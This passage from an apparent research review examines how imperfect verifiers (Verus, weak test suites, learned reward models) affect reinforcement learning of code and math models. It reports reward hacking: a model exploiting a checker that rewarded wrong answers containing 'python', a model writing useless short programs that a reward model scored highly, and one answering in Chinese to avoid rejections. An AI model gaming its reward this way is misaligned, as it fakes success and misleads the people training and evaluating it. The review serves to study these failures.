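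The analysis assumes that every incorrect program has the same chance of being accepted. But a verifier may reject nearly all incorrect programs and always accept one particular kind. If that kind is rare at first and correct programs pass 90% of the time, $f$ starts close to zero and $t - f$ close to 0.9. However, programs of that kind have a higher expected reward than correct ones, so training makes them more common and $f$ rises.

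Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which a model learned to exploit a deliberate flaw in the checker, which rewarded incorrect answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because correct answers earned more reward.

### Training only on accepted programs

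GRPO could penalize correct programs that Verus rejects, so Wilf and colleagues train only on programs that Verus accepts. Their model makes ten attempts at each specification. They keep at most one accepted program per specification and train the original model to reproduce these programs. They then repeat the process with the improved model and new specifications written by a language model.

With this method, a fraction $(1-p)f/a$ of the training examples are incorrect, which is zero if the verifier is sound. False rejections can make the examples less varied, because solutions that Verus can't prove never appear. They can also give the model that writes new specifications wrong information about difficulty. The model receives the pass rates for earlier specifications, and a solvable one looks "impossible" if Verus rejects every correct attempt.

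Wilf and colleagues also trained a version on all the generated programs, including those Verus rejected, to find out how much verification mattered. The table shows how often a single attempt passed Verus on three benchmarks, averaged over five runs.

| Benchmark | Trained on accepted programs | Trained on all programs |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | 65.63% | 31.82% |
| MBPP | 25.25% | 11.31% |
| HumanEval | 16.18% | 7.75% |

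Filtering roughly doubled the success rate. Without filtering, the new specifications seem to have helped little. A model trained only on accepted solutions to the original Dafny2Verus problems reached 34.46%.

However, the experiment compares Verus with no verifier, so it doesn't show how much better Verus is than a test suite, which would also have removed many bad programs. The final evaluation also uses Verus to measure success, so a correct program that lacks the necessary annotations counts as a failure. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write annotations that Verus accepts rather than writing better code.

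### Evidence from flawed rewards for code

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares a weak test suite with a stronger one as the source of reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems. The weak suite is the original tests, about three per problem, and the stronger one is a separate set of about 105 per problem. Each suite was used in five runs of 400 steps, with everything else kept the same.

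False acceptances inflated the training reward with the weak suite by 8.37 percentage points but did the model little measurable harm. On new problems, the model trained with the stronger suite scored only 0.20 points higher, and the results ruled out a difference of more than about 0.75 points.

This is surprising, since the weak suite accepts the same incorrect programs every time. But the share of false acceptances did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The incorrect programs also looked like real attempts to solve particular problems, so there may have been no general trick to learn. The result might differ for larger models or longer training. The stronger suite was imperfect too. The researchers reviewed all 2,821 false acceptances in these runs and confirmed only about 48% as incorrect.

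A learned verifier caused much more damage in another experiment by Reddy and Karmakar, also with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MBPP. They fitted a simple reward model to 1,600 programs with known test results and used it as the reward for 400 steps of GRPO. Its scores for the model's programs kept rising, but the share of the test-based reward that those programs would have earned rose to 0.62 and then fell to 0.06. By the end, the model was writing useless programs of about 17 tokens that the reward model scored highly on every problem.

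Updating the reward model during training prevented most of this. Every 25 steps, Reddy and Karmakar ran a tenth of the recent programs and refitted the reward model to the results. The final test-based reward was 0.40, or 0.29 when a language model supplied the new labels instead of real tests. These figures come from a single run of each version. The reward model did not cause all of the decline, because the result also fell from a peak of 0.69 to 0.46 when the tests supplied the reward directly.

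False rejections also make training measurably less effective. Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 1,200 problems for which exact output comparison rejects the reference solution. The model's score on the benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 25.1% to 27.2% with exact comparison as the reward, and to 33.2% with model-written special judges, which can recognize several correct outputs. They had selected these problems because exact comparison fails on them, so the large difference isn't typical. On the full set of 26,000 problems, about a tenth of which need a special judge, the gain from using special judges was only one percentage point, from 37.2% to 38.2%.

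### Where the studies agree and conflict

Gupta and Joshi conclude in their review that whether a model can learn to trigger a verifier's mistakes matters more than how often they occur, which helps reconcile these results. A model can get useless short programs accepted on any problem, while the false acceptances on MBPP seem to be scattered errors that it can't easily exploit.

This distinction also explains some apparent contradictions. One study in the review, which looked at rewards flipped at random, concludes that an imperfect verifier is good enough. Another concludes that noisy data is destructive, but it used incorrect reference answers that the model itself had produced, so the errors consistently matched the model's mistakes.

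The effect of false rejections also depends on whether they follow a pattern. In one study of math training, ordinary false rejections slowed early learning and reduced the final score from 54.5% to 51.8%. If a checker rejects every correct answer in some area, the model can stop improving there. A model may also learn to avoid the rejections without getting better at the task. When one checker rejected answers in English, the model started answering in Chinese.

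According to the theory, random rewards should teach a model nothing because $t = f$, but they improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a math benchmark by 21.4 percentage points. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, though the model may have already seen the benchmark's problems. The result matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks were in mathematics, and no study trained coding agents on long tasks with an imperfect verifier.

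Researchers also disagree about what to look for in a verifier. Some recommend precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, while Rad and colleagues recommend a large $t - f$. These can favor different verifiers. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and can train with either of these:

| Verifier | $t$ | $f$ | $t - f$ | Accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
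| Strict | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 91% |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 54% |

The strict verifier is better for returning the first accepted program or for training only on accepted programs, provided that the model can make enough attempts. For GRPO, the lenient verifier gives correct programs an average advantage that is only about 14% larger by Rad and colleagues' formula. Its $t - f$ is almost twice as large, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes most of that difference.

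That formula describes large groups, however. With groups of eight programs, the strict verifier would reject all eight about 48% of the time, leaving the model nothing to learn from, compared with 3% for the lenient one. The lenient verifier therefore has an advantage if its mistakes are random. But if the model can learn to trigger false acceptances, the lenient verifier's $f$ may rise above 0.20 during training.
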